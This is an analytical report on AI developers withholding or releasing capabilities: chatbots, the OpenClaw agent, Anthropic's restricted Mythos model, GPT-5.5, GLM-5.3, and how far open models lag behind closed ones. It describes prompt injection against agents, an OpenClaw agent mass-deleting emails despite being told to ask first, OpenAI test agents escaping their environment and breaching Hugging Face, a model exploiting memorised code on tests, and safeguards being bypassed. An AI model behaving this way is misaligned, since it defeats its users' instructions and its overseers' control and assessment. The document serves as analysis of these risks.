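| 1 February 2023 | OpenAI | Starts selling ChatGPT Plus for $20 a month |
| 6 February 2023 | Google | Announces its chatbot, Bard |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft | Opens a preview of a chatbot in its Bing search engine |
| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic | Releases Claude |
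| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI | Releases GPT-4 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google | Opens Bard to users in the United States and Britain |

Bard ran on LaMDA, the same family of models that Google had considered too risky to release in December. Google may have improved the model over the winter, but the risks had changed more. Once millions of people were using a chatbot that made mistakes, Google risked less by releasing another one and more by having none. Google still had reason to fear embarrassment. After an advertisement for Bard contained a wrong answer about a space telescope, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

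Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and had a far smaller share of the search market to protect than Google. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance. Ten days after launching the Bing chatbot, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each because longer ones had produced hostile and bizarre replies.

In March, Anthropic said it had begun to release Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In the 2026 podcast, Amodei said Anthropic felt free to release its model because the arms race had already begun.

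This suggests that Anthropic's main worry had always been setting off a race, rather than harm to Claude's users. OpenAI's launch removed the concern about a race but didn't make Claude safer to talk to, although Anthropic had used the extra months for testing.

### Harm to users and the pace of competition

Google's worry, unlike Anthropic's, was that a chatbot would mislead or insult its users. Chatbots did give confident wrong answers, and three years later Pichai was still telling people not to "blindly trust everything they say" (Tubefilter, 2025). Some users have come to more serious harm, but often while using later, more engaging models, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. ChatGPT ran on OpenAI's servers, so the company could correct the model when it learned of a problem.

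Nobody could reverse the effect on competition. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a New York research organisation, called the competition "a race to the bottom". In an article on the institute's website, she worries that companies are releasing products before anyone fully understands how they behave and how people might misuse them. Pichai said in the 2026 interview that Google's yearly capital spending had grown from $30 billion to about $180 billion, though he attributed this to customer demand.

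How much OpenAI should be blamed for the race depends on what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI had been considering a March launch, and according to NDTV, Pichai told a conference that "in a different world" Google would probably have released its own chatbot a few months later. Going by those plans, OpenAI's hurried launch brought public chatbots forward by about four months. A March launch would presumably have been just as popular and set off much the same race.

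The early launch also had benefits. Perrigo notes that ChatGPT's release made regulators aware of dangers that Amodei had worried about for years, and by July 2023 Amodei was testifying about them in the Senate. Politicians would not have become as aware of these dangers if only a few laboratories had known about the model.

### Did anyone withhold a personal agent like OpenClaw?

An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task in many steps rather than only answer a question. OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's own computer and sends requests to a model such as Claude. The model chooses an action, OpenClaw performs it and returns the result, and this repeats until the task is finished. Users send it instructions through WhatsApp or Slack. It can clear an inbox, book a restaurant or check someone in for a flight, according to Fortune (2026).

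Steinberger had tried an early version of a personal agent months before he built OpenClaw, but moved on because he assumed the large AI companies would make one. By November 2025 they hadn't. "I was annoyed that it didn't exist, so I just prompted it into existence," he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for OpenClaw*), meaning that he had AI write much of the code. OpenClaw spread quickly in early 2026.

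The main evidence that large companies had held back is Steinberger's opinion. In Dawn's *OpenClaw creator says AI agent future is coming* (2026), he said large companies couldn't have produced OpenClaw because they would have "worried too much about what could go wrong". He had joined OpenAI by then and may have learned how such companies make decisions, but he gave no example of one that had built a similar agent and withheld it.

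The companies were already selling much of the same ability. Anthropic had let developers use Claude to operate a computer since October 2024, though it advised them to use an isolated machine with few privileges. During 2025, several firms sold coding agents that could edit files and run commands. United Nations University argues that OpenClaw's contribution was to move agents from the programmer's terminal into messaging apps, where people who couldn't code could use them. Researchers quoted in *How AI Assistants Are Moving the Security Goalposts* say OpenClaw was only possible because models like Claude were publicly available.

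So the companies had withheld, at most, an agent that ordinary people could leave to work unattended across all their accounts with few restrictions. Anthropic's advice shows that security was one concern. The companies may also have thought such agents too unreliable to sell, or simply not have got round to offering one.

### What went wrong, and who followed

The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that the agent reads. A model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions. TechSpot's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) can manage your entire digital life* warned that a hijacked OpenClaw could give hackers total control of a device and its owner's accounts. Other people in a chat group might be able to give it instructions by posting a message.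 Some users had also given it their credit card details.

Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* cites an investigation by the security firm Gen Threat Labs, which found more than 18,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed to attack from the internet. Almost 15%, or around 2,700, contained malicious instructions. The investigation doesn't show how many owners lost money or data. In China, where OpenClaw was especially popular, the cybersecurity authorities and the IT ministry issued warnings.

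Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, told OpenClaw to ask before acting, but it began deleting her emails in bulk anyway (Krebs on Security, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her instruction was text for the model to interpret, whereas a permission setting in the software could have blocked the deletions.

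Steinberger told the news agency AFP, in the interview that Dawn published, that he had deliberately left OpenClaw hard to install so that people would first read about prompt injection and the mistakes AI can make. He was unhappy that other companies were now selling easier ways to install it. But he compared the program to a hammer, which can also hurt its user, and asked whether people should stop making hammers.

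Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, joined OpenAI in February 2026 to build an agent that "even my mum can use". Help Net Security's *OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI* quotes him as saying that building one would need much more thought about safety. OpenClaw remained open source.

Other large companies responded within about two months of OpenClaw becoming popular, and hardly any of them can have needed that time to invent the technology. The Information reported that OpenClaw's success had "lit a fire under" companies developing personal agents. At a conference in March, Nvidia presented NemoClaw, software meant to make such agents more reliable and secure, and its chief executive said every company needed an OpenClaw strategy. About a week later, according to Tech Brew, Anthropic announced its own agent that can use a person's computer.

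### Danger, or what they stood to lose?

Applying the six questions to Google and OpenAI gives a fairly clear answer. Both knew that chatbots made things up, and both wanted people to have useful ones. OpenAI could present its errors as part of an experiment, while Google would have risked its reputation for reliable answers. Google could also reconsider once ChatGPT had changed what Google stood to lose, and it did so within weeks. OpenAI knew that Google was holding back LaMDA, but it would have had little reason to treat Google's fear of embarrassment as evidence that chatbots were bad for everyone.

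The comparison with Anthropic is closer to the unilateralist's curse. Anthropic foresaw a race, but OpenAI, which expected at most 100,000 users in the first week, evidently didn't foresee one on that scale. Correcting this error about the launch's consequences might not have changed the decision, though. Altman had also warned publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and by the Reuters account he was already racing. If he had known how popular ChatGPT would be, he would have had even more reason to launch before Anthropic did.

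Amodei compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, although both would be better off cooperating. In that comparison, as in Tan's model of rivals racing to deploy, the problem is that private and common interests differ, not that anyone misjudges the harm. Anthropic's forecast of a race proved correct, but people still dispute whether the race has done more harm than good.

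OpenClaw is harder to assess because it isn't clear that any peers were withholding anything. Steinberger expected some harm and published anyway, so he would probably have published even if a large company's security team had described the risks to him in detail. He gave the program away and said he wanted to show people the future, which suggests that he was motivated more by his values than by money, though the program won him a job at OpenAI. The security problems that experts predicted have appeared, but nobody has measured the total damage or compared it with the time that OpenClaw saves its users.

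## What happened after Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in 2026?

In 2022 Anthropic did not release its first chatbot because it feared setting off a race. On 7 April 2026 it held back Claude Mythos Preview because it feared what hackers would do with it. It let only selected organisations use the model, to find and repair flaws in important software. Later that month OpenAI released a model with some of the same ability to the public, and by September anyone could download another such model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

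### What Mythos Preview could do

Breaking into a computer usually takes skill at finding a vulnerability, which is a mistake in the software, and at building an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. Defenders need both skills too. They look for vulnerabilities to repair them, and they build working exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real and show how serious it is.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as a general-purpose model that is "strikingly capable at computer security tasks". It scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a test built from past vulnerabilities in real software. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, scored 66.6%, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

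The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also tested it on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

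The simulated network was an easy target in some ways, because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI couldn't say how the model would do against well-defended ones.

### Why Anthropic restricted it

A primary reason Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview was that the model could turn vulnerabilities into the components of an attack and then combine those components into a complete one, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026).

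Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave vetted defenders access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to use it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls this a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies. The aim was to let these companies fix their software before attackers had a similar model, a head start that Commey calls a defender-first window.

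The partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Anthropic. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, also found a sharp rise in the number of serious vulnerabilities that 21 large organisations reported in official records. The number was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged the model as good as elite human researchers, although the model didn't find any new kinds of flaw.

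The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, were less impressed. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in their code and raised four false alarms. But curl is one of the most thoroughly checked pieces of software, and its maintainers had already searched it with other AI tools. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the model would perform on ordinary software, where more flaws remain.

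### Was the danger a pretext?

Some people suspected that Anthropic had restricted the model because it cost too much to offer widely, or because a model too dangerous to release makes good publicity. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a sceptic who complained that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and thought Anthropic was "planting seeds in the hype garden". The think tank CEPA attributes some of the alarm to a deliberate publicity campaign for regulatory capture, meaning rules that would favour Anthropic over its competitors.

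Two outside organizations, AISI and the security company XBOW, evaluated Mythos Preview. XBOW tested it with a team of ten experts and called it "a major advance", The Decoder reported. These tests show that the ability was real, but not why Anthropic withheld the model. A company can sincerely fear misuse and also enjoy the attention, much as OpenAI's critics said of GPT-2. The credits count somewhat against the cost explanation, because a company trying to save computing would be unlikely to give away $100 million worth of it, though this is still cheaper than serving everybody.

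A more modest criticism is that Mythos mainly made existing methods easier. A person quoted in Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) said Mythos could find more than earlier models, with less detailed instructions. This is reassuring about expert hackers, who could already write detailed instructions, but not about less skilled ones.

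### How big a jump was it?

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (likely range three to thirteen), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (likely range one to five).

It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Glasswing's partners found so many partly because they were suddenly spending much more on the search. AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantages were that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which flaws matter. Both save experts a lot of time, since someone has to check every report.

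Anthropic was therefore mainly withholding the ability to build exploits. Defenders outside Glasswing could already find many vulnerabilities with commercially available models, but had less help proving which were dangerous.

### OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5

OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available later in April, with safeguards against its use for hacking. In AISI's first comparison, the two models performed similarly. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview, and completed the 32-step simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10. The difference on the simulated attack is very weak evidence that either model is better, because two models with the same true success rate of 25% would get different results over ten attempts about four times in five.

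Some early tests of Mythos Preview used the weaker of its two versions, though many people took such results to mean that OpenAI had released what Anthropic considered too dangerous. Epoch AI found that the weaker version was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Glasswing's partners received was much better at building exploits. A newer version that AISI tested in May completed the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

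Results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, also show a gap in exploit building. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models can exploit known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-5.5 did slightly better on a set of difficult hacking puzzles, scoring 70.5% to Mythos Preview's 65.6%.

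CAISI switched off some of the safeguards on both models for these tests, so the public could do less with GPT-5.5 than its scores suggest. OpenAI kept a more permissive version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for organisations that register. Outside testing suggested this version was as good as Mythos at finding bugs and writing exploits, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). So OpenAI also restricted its strongest hacking tool, but it was quicker than Anthropic to trust safeguards on a public model.

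Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release didn't lead to a disaster. This is some evidence that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate for that model, but it doesn't show that Anthropic could safely have released the stronger Mythos Preview without safeguards.

### Anthropic's own general release

On 9 June, two months after announcing the restriction, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards that pass some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic also offered Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, only to vetted organisations. Mythos 5 did modestly better than Mythos Preview on Anthropic's hacking tests.

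Anthropic ended up with much the same arrangement as OpenAI, a public model with safeguards and a less restricted one for defenders. The public model had not become less capable, so either Anthropic now trusted its safeguards or it no longer wanted to leave the market to its rivals, and the timing fits both explanations.

Both companies could still change their minds. SecureWorld's *Alert* notes that Anthropic or an American regulator can switch off access to Mythos, as happened in June, which nobody can do with an open-weight model.

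### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Z.ai, which researchers from Tsinghua University founded in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 on 16 June. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* explains why it was an exaggeration to say, as some commentators soon did, that the model rivalled Mythos. GLM-5.2 scored 39% in a test covering a single type of flaw, ahead of two set-ups of Anthropic's coding agent, which scored 37% and 28%. But the test measured how well models find flaws, and earlier models were already good at that.

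GLM-5.2 was much worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits. CAISI measured its ExploitBench score at 21.4%, well under half of Mythos Preview's, and judged its overall hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6. It was still probably the most capable open model for hacking at the time.

In July another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, overtook it with Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested the model before its weights were released. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but didn't build a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, whereas the best closed models built about 20. It completed the 32-step simulated attack once in ten attempts. Three months earlier, Mythos Preview was the only model that had completed it.

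### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but did not publish the weights immediately. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that the company wanted about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen the model's safeguards. In the meantime it gave selected partners access, and it planned to limit the most sensitive functions of its own service to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said he knew of no previous case in which a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

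Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. In *GLM-5.3*, the notes published with the weights, the company says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" and that the largest gains were in building exploits. The score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4% without any change to the base model.

Z.ai published the weights after the delay. Safeguards on open weights are weak, and the company acknowledged in its announcement that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model, as Axios reported in August.

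### Who should have the tools?

Z.ai argued that advanced tools for defence should be open, and that a few closed providers shouldn't decide who gets them. Volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on, and small security teams are unlikely to be invited into a programme like Glasswing. Z.ai offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws and launched OpenVuln, a service that scans code with GLM-5.3.

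SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that Glasswing had left many vulnerabilities undiscovered.

The best support for Z.ai's argument came from an accident at OpenAI. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to use leading American models to investigate, but their safeguards blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2 instead. Campbell and colleagues had found the same problem among students defending networks. Hugging Face is not a typical small organisation, though, and a better process for approving defenders might have helped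 it just as well.

However, Hugging Face's experience doesn't settle whether Z.ai had to publish the weights. Z.ai could have scanned open-source projects and sold access to verified defenders while keeping GLM-5.3 on its own servers. Publishing the weights lets attackers as well as defenders use the model without depending on Z.ai.

### What Z.ai stood to gain

Z.ai went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, and CAISI notes that its market value had risen from $7 billion to $65 billion by mid-July. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, so investors were paying for future growth. The company was planning a second listing in Shanghai to raise more money. Releasing open weights had made it popular with foreign programmers, and it earned money from subscriptions and running the models for customers.

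Z.ai's announcement compared GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's models and echoed the language of Project Glasswing. In June the Chinese security company 360 had already said that its own system for finding vulnerabilities matched Mythos. Both companies seem to have been responding to the gap in the market that Anthropic left when it restricted Mythos. The gap was limited, because Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were already on sale to the public. Customers could download and alter Z.ai's model, but not those two.

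KrASIA reports that Z.ai's shares fell 3.6% on the day of the announcement, after a huge rise earlier in the summer. Investors may have already expected the release, so the fall is weak evidence of what Z.ai's managers hoped to gain.

### Greg Brockman's objection

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open-weight models with hacking skills at or near the best available would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, points out that he wrote this only weeks after OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face.

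Losing control of a model during a test embarrassed OpenAI, but it doesn't refute Brockman's claim that open weights make attacks cheaper. OpenAI also sells models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it would benefit from rules against releasing open-weight models like it.

The article suggests that people may be more alarmed than the threat warrants, because Kimi K3 failed to build any complete exploits in tests by AISI and CAISI. That result was reassuring about Kimi K3 but didn't hold for GLM-5.3.

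### Why the measurements differ

Z.ai said that its GLM-5.3 model was near Anthropic's best at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. Anthropic then reported on 29 September, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), that GLM-5.3 was almost as good as Mythos Preview at building exploits. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures from Anthropic's tests, which appear below with Z.ai's.

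| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Z.ai | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | Z.ai | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, tasks completed in six hours | Z.ai | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 attempts |
| Complete exploits in open-source projects | Anthropic | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |

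The apparent conflict arises mainly because the two companies compared GLM-5.3 with different models. Z.ai used Mythos 5, from June, and Anthropic used Mythos Preview, from April. CAISI had measured Mythos Preview at 57.2% on ExploitBench, close to the 54.4% that Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. Both companies can therefore be right, since GLM-5.3 was about as good at building exploits as the model Anthropic had restricted in April, and well behind the one it was restricting in August.

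The tests also have different scoring rules. ExploitBench normally gives a model credit for each stage it reaches toward a full exploit, while Anthropic counted only full exploits. GLM-5.2 scored over 20% on ExploitBench but, like Opus 4.6, completed no exploits on Anthropic's test of open-source projects.

Even counts of complete exploits aren't always comparable. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found that the best closed models built complete exploits for about half of ExploitBench's flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 14% of attempts. Newer models may be much better, or Anthropic may have used a stricter standard or given the models less help.

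Z.ai's claim to have the best score on CyberGym is the least informative of these results. Epoch considered that test close to its practical maximum, so a lead of 0.7 points is very weak evidence of which model is better. Z.ai's notes also attribute the rival scores to Fable 5, while Reuters attributes them to Mythos 5. The underlying model is the same, but it matters whether its safeguards were on.

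A model may also score well because it has seen the answers. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, put flaws into open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model used code it remembered from training in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model can find a flaw by comparing the altered code with the original it remembers. This would help less with private software it has never seen. Irregular had noticed the same behavior in closed models, so all of the scores are less reliable, not just Z.ai's.

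Anthropic had reasons to make GLM-5.3 look dangerous, since it competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting models like this one. It also had a reason not to, because the comparison suggests that a free model can do much of what Anthropic reserves for vetted customers. Testers with less at stake broadly support Anthropic's finding. CAISI's assessment of 17 September, which Fasano and colleagues quote, found GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model. It still trailed the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

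### What people have done with it

By 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3*, Blanco (2026) credits this observation to Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who thinks it weakens the case for banning open models. Many people could have misused the model, since its download page later showed about 410,000 downloads in a month.

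But a month is a short time, and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker used, especially if it ran on the attacker's own computer. Attackers may also need time to work a new model into their methods, as they did with GPT-2's successors.

Criminals and governments are already using other open tools. In the week Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, researchers at the security company Dream reported that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The attackers can't have used GLM-5.3's weights, which weren't public yet, but the case shows that some attackers would want such a model.

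The evidence of defensive use is more specific but comes mostly from the developers. Z.ai reports a count of flaws found, as Anthropic does for Glasswing, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 rather than GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can also help defenders. Finding a flaw protects users only after someone fixes it and they install the fix, and neither company's total shows how often that has happened.

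### Did OpenAI and Z.ai misjudge the harm?

OpenAI had less reason than Anthropic to expect serious harm, because GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at building exploits and had safeguards. Like Anthropic, it broadly wanted defenders to get the strongest tools first. It knew about Anthropic's restriction, which was world news, and its own registration system dealt with the same danger. It would probably have released GPT-5.5 even if it had accepted Anthropic's view of the risk, since Anthropic released a stronger model on similar terms in June. Anthropic restricted Mythos mostly out of concern about harm, though cost and publicity may have contributed.

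Events have mostly supported OpenAI's judgement about the public release. The worst known incident involved agents in OpenAI's own tests, not customers using GPT-5.5. The unilateralist's curse explains little of what OpenAI did, because the two companies disagreed about timing and how far to trust safeguards, and they were competing for the same customers.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the harm its peers feared. It also responded to their restraint more directly than most first movers have, by copying parts of Glasswing and arguing that the rest left out too many defenders. It shared its peers' aim of making software safer but valued open access more than they did. Its peers were worried about harm, but they also had paid products to protect.

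Z.ai would probably have published the weights even if it had shared Anthropic's higher estimate of the danger, though perhaps after a longer delay. The best clue is its timetable, because it announced roughly when it would publish before it had finished assessing the model. The assessment could improve the safeguards, but Z.ai evidently didn't expect it to change the decision, even though the model had already turned out better at building exploits than the company had planned. Z.ai's reputation also depended on open models.

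Z.ai expected open access to help defenders more than attackers, and it is still unclear whether that was too optimistic. There had been no publicly attributed attack by early October, which fits the forecast, but attackers could also have been using the model without anyone noticing.

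## How long do withheld capabilities stay withheld, and what does the delay buy?

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 less than five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Clearview had a working product about six years after Google said it had withheld face search. The lag depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, so the table gives both.

| Capability | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag | The first mover's version |
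|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | May 2011: Google says it has withheld it | 2017: Clearview has a working tool | About 6 years | Stronger, and without consent |
| GPT-2 | February 2019: OpenAI withholds the full model | August 2019: two students publish a copy | 6 months | About equal on most tests |
| Image generation | Spring 2022: OpenAI limits access to DALL-E 2 | August 2022: Stability AI publishes weights | 4 to 5 months | Similar, with a removable filter |
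| Voice cloning | November 2016: Adobe demonstrates VoCo | January 2023: ElevenLabs opens to the public | About 6 years | Stronger; needs far less speech |
| Chatbots | Spring 2022: Google and Anthropic keep theirs internal | November 2022: OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 6 to 8 months | No public comparison |
| Hacking, behind safeguards | 7 April 2026: Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | 23 April 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 16 days | Weaker at building exploits |
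| Hacking, open weights | 7 April 2026: as above | Late August 2026: Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3 | Under 5 months | Nearly equal at building exploits |

Hacking appears twice because OpenAI sold access to a model behind safeguards, while Z.ai published its model's weights. The date for GPT-5.5 comes from Epoch AI's model data. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's protected models.

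The two six-year lags partly reflect immature technology. Google's system needed a dozen or more photos of a person, and VoCo needed 20 minutes of speech. Both lags shrink if they are measured from when a large company had something closer to what the first mover sold. Facebook's staff had a face recognition app in 2015, about two years before Clearview's tool worked. OpenAI built Voice Engine in late 2022, a few months at most before ElevenLabs opened.

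### How far open models trail closed ones

A handful of cases is too few for an average, but researchers who track open-weight models can make many more comparisons. They take an open model's test score, find the earliest closed model that did as well, and measure the time between the two releases. This gap shows how soon people can download an ability they could previously only rent. It differs slightly from the lag in the table because most closed developers sell the ability and hold back only the weights, often to protect their income.

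For hacking, the most careful public measurement is AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026. It puts recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. In AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually take ten years' experience in security. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. AISI also ran each model ten times on the 32-step simulated attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GLM-5.2 got only as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which accounts for the upper end of the range.

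AISI considers the simulated attack weaker evidence than the short tasks. It has few such simulations, and a model may get stuck because it can't keep to a long plan rather than because it can't hack. The testers also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap is probably a little smaller. They warned that the result doesn't predict how soon open models will match the large jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

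GLM-5.3 came out a month later, and estimates of its lag differ. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that combines many tests. If the 6-7 months count back from August, GLM-5.3 was level with the closed models of about February. In Anthropic's tests of exploit building, it performed close to a model from April.

Estimates for general ability are mostly shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models going back to 2024 on a single scale and found that several leading open releases were two to six months behind at launch. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open model had appeared since. The best American open model,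 Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at its release.

It's unclear whether hacking skill spreads more slowly than other abilities. Epoch AI's figures suggest that it does, but CAISI found the reverse for GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from February on hacking and one from the previous December overall. The estimated lag depends heavily on which closed model is treated as the equal. In the comments on the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, DeepSeek V4-Pro comes out five months behind one group of models and eight or nine months behind another.

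A lag in months also doesn't measure the difference in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures models by the length of task they can complete and puts open models about 4.4 months behind. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so they can complete tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can (2^(4.4/5.5)). If progress speeds up, the same lag in months will mean a wider gap in ability.

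### What makes a lag long or short?

GPT-3 stayed out of reach for much longer than recent models have. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier, traces how other developers caught up after OpenAI described GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months but didn't announce it for another year. Outsiders waited 23 months to get the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3, Meta's OPT-175B, and Meta gave them only to researchers it approved.

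Cottier concluded that the main obstacle was the cost of computing, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train large models. He estimated that OpenAI spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including failed attempts, and that Meta spent about $6 million to match it two years later. Better chips accounted for part of the saving, and published methods and free software had made the work easier. EleutherAI, the volunteer group that Connor Leahy co-founded, had not managed to match GPT-3.

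Developers can also learn from a published paper that a model is worth building. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computers to build something like GPT-3, but according to Cottier they didn't realise how useful it would be until they saw OpenAI's paper. He guessed that without the relevant papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to make the discovery, with a plausible range of one to eighteen months. OpenAI had held back its paper for about four months, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

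Many of Rethink Priorities' figures are rough, and some ranges span a factor of ten. The study covers nine language models and ends in 2022, so it's better evidence of what slows copying than of how long copying takes now.

Data was a minor obstacle for GPT-3. Cottier estimated that gathering the training text cost about $660,000, a small fraction of the cost of computing. Data was the main obstacle for face search, and Clearview overcame it by scraping sites that forbade scraping.

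A developer can also save time by training its model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at Graphistry suggested that Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They haven't proved it, and Z.ai didn't respond to a request for comment. Distillation requires many of the stronger model's answers, so selling a model to the public makes it possible, and restricting access should slow it down.

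The risk of being sued lengthens the delay before a withheld capability is released, because it deters the companies best able to release it. The Illinois lawsuit against Facebook probably had this effect on face search. That left the market to a start-up, which needed time to build its own database.

### Time used and time that merely passes

AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as "preparation time" for defenders. The value of that time depends on how people use it, and they seem to have made the least use of the longest delays in the table. Six years after Schmidt's warning about face search, the United States still had no national law on it. In the six years between VoCo and ElevenLabs, nobody established the watermarks and consent checks that Adobe's presenter had talked about. American regulators outlawed cloned voices in robocalls only after someone had faked President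 Biden's voice.

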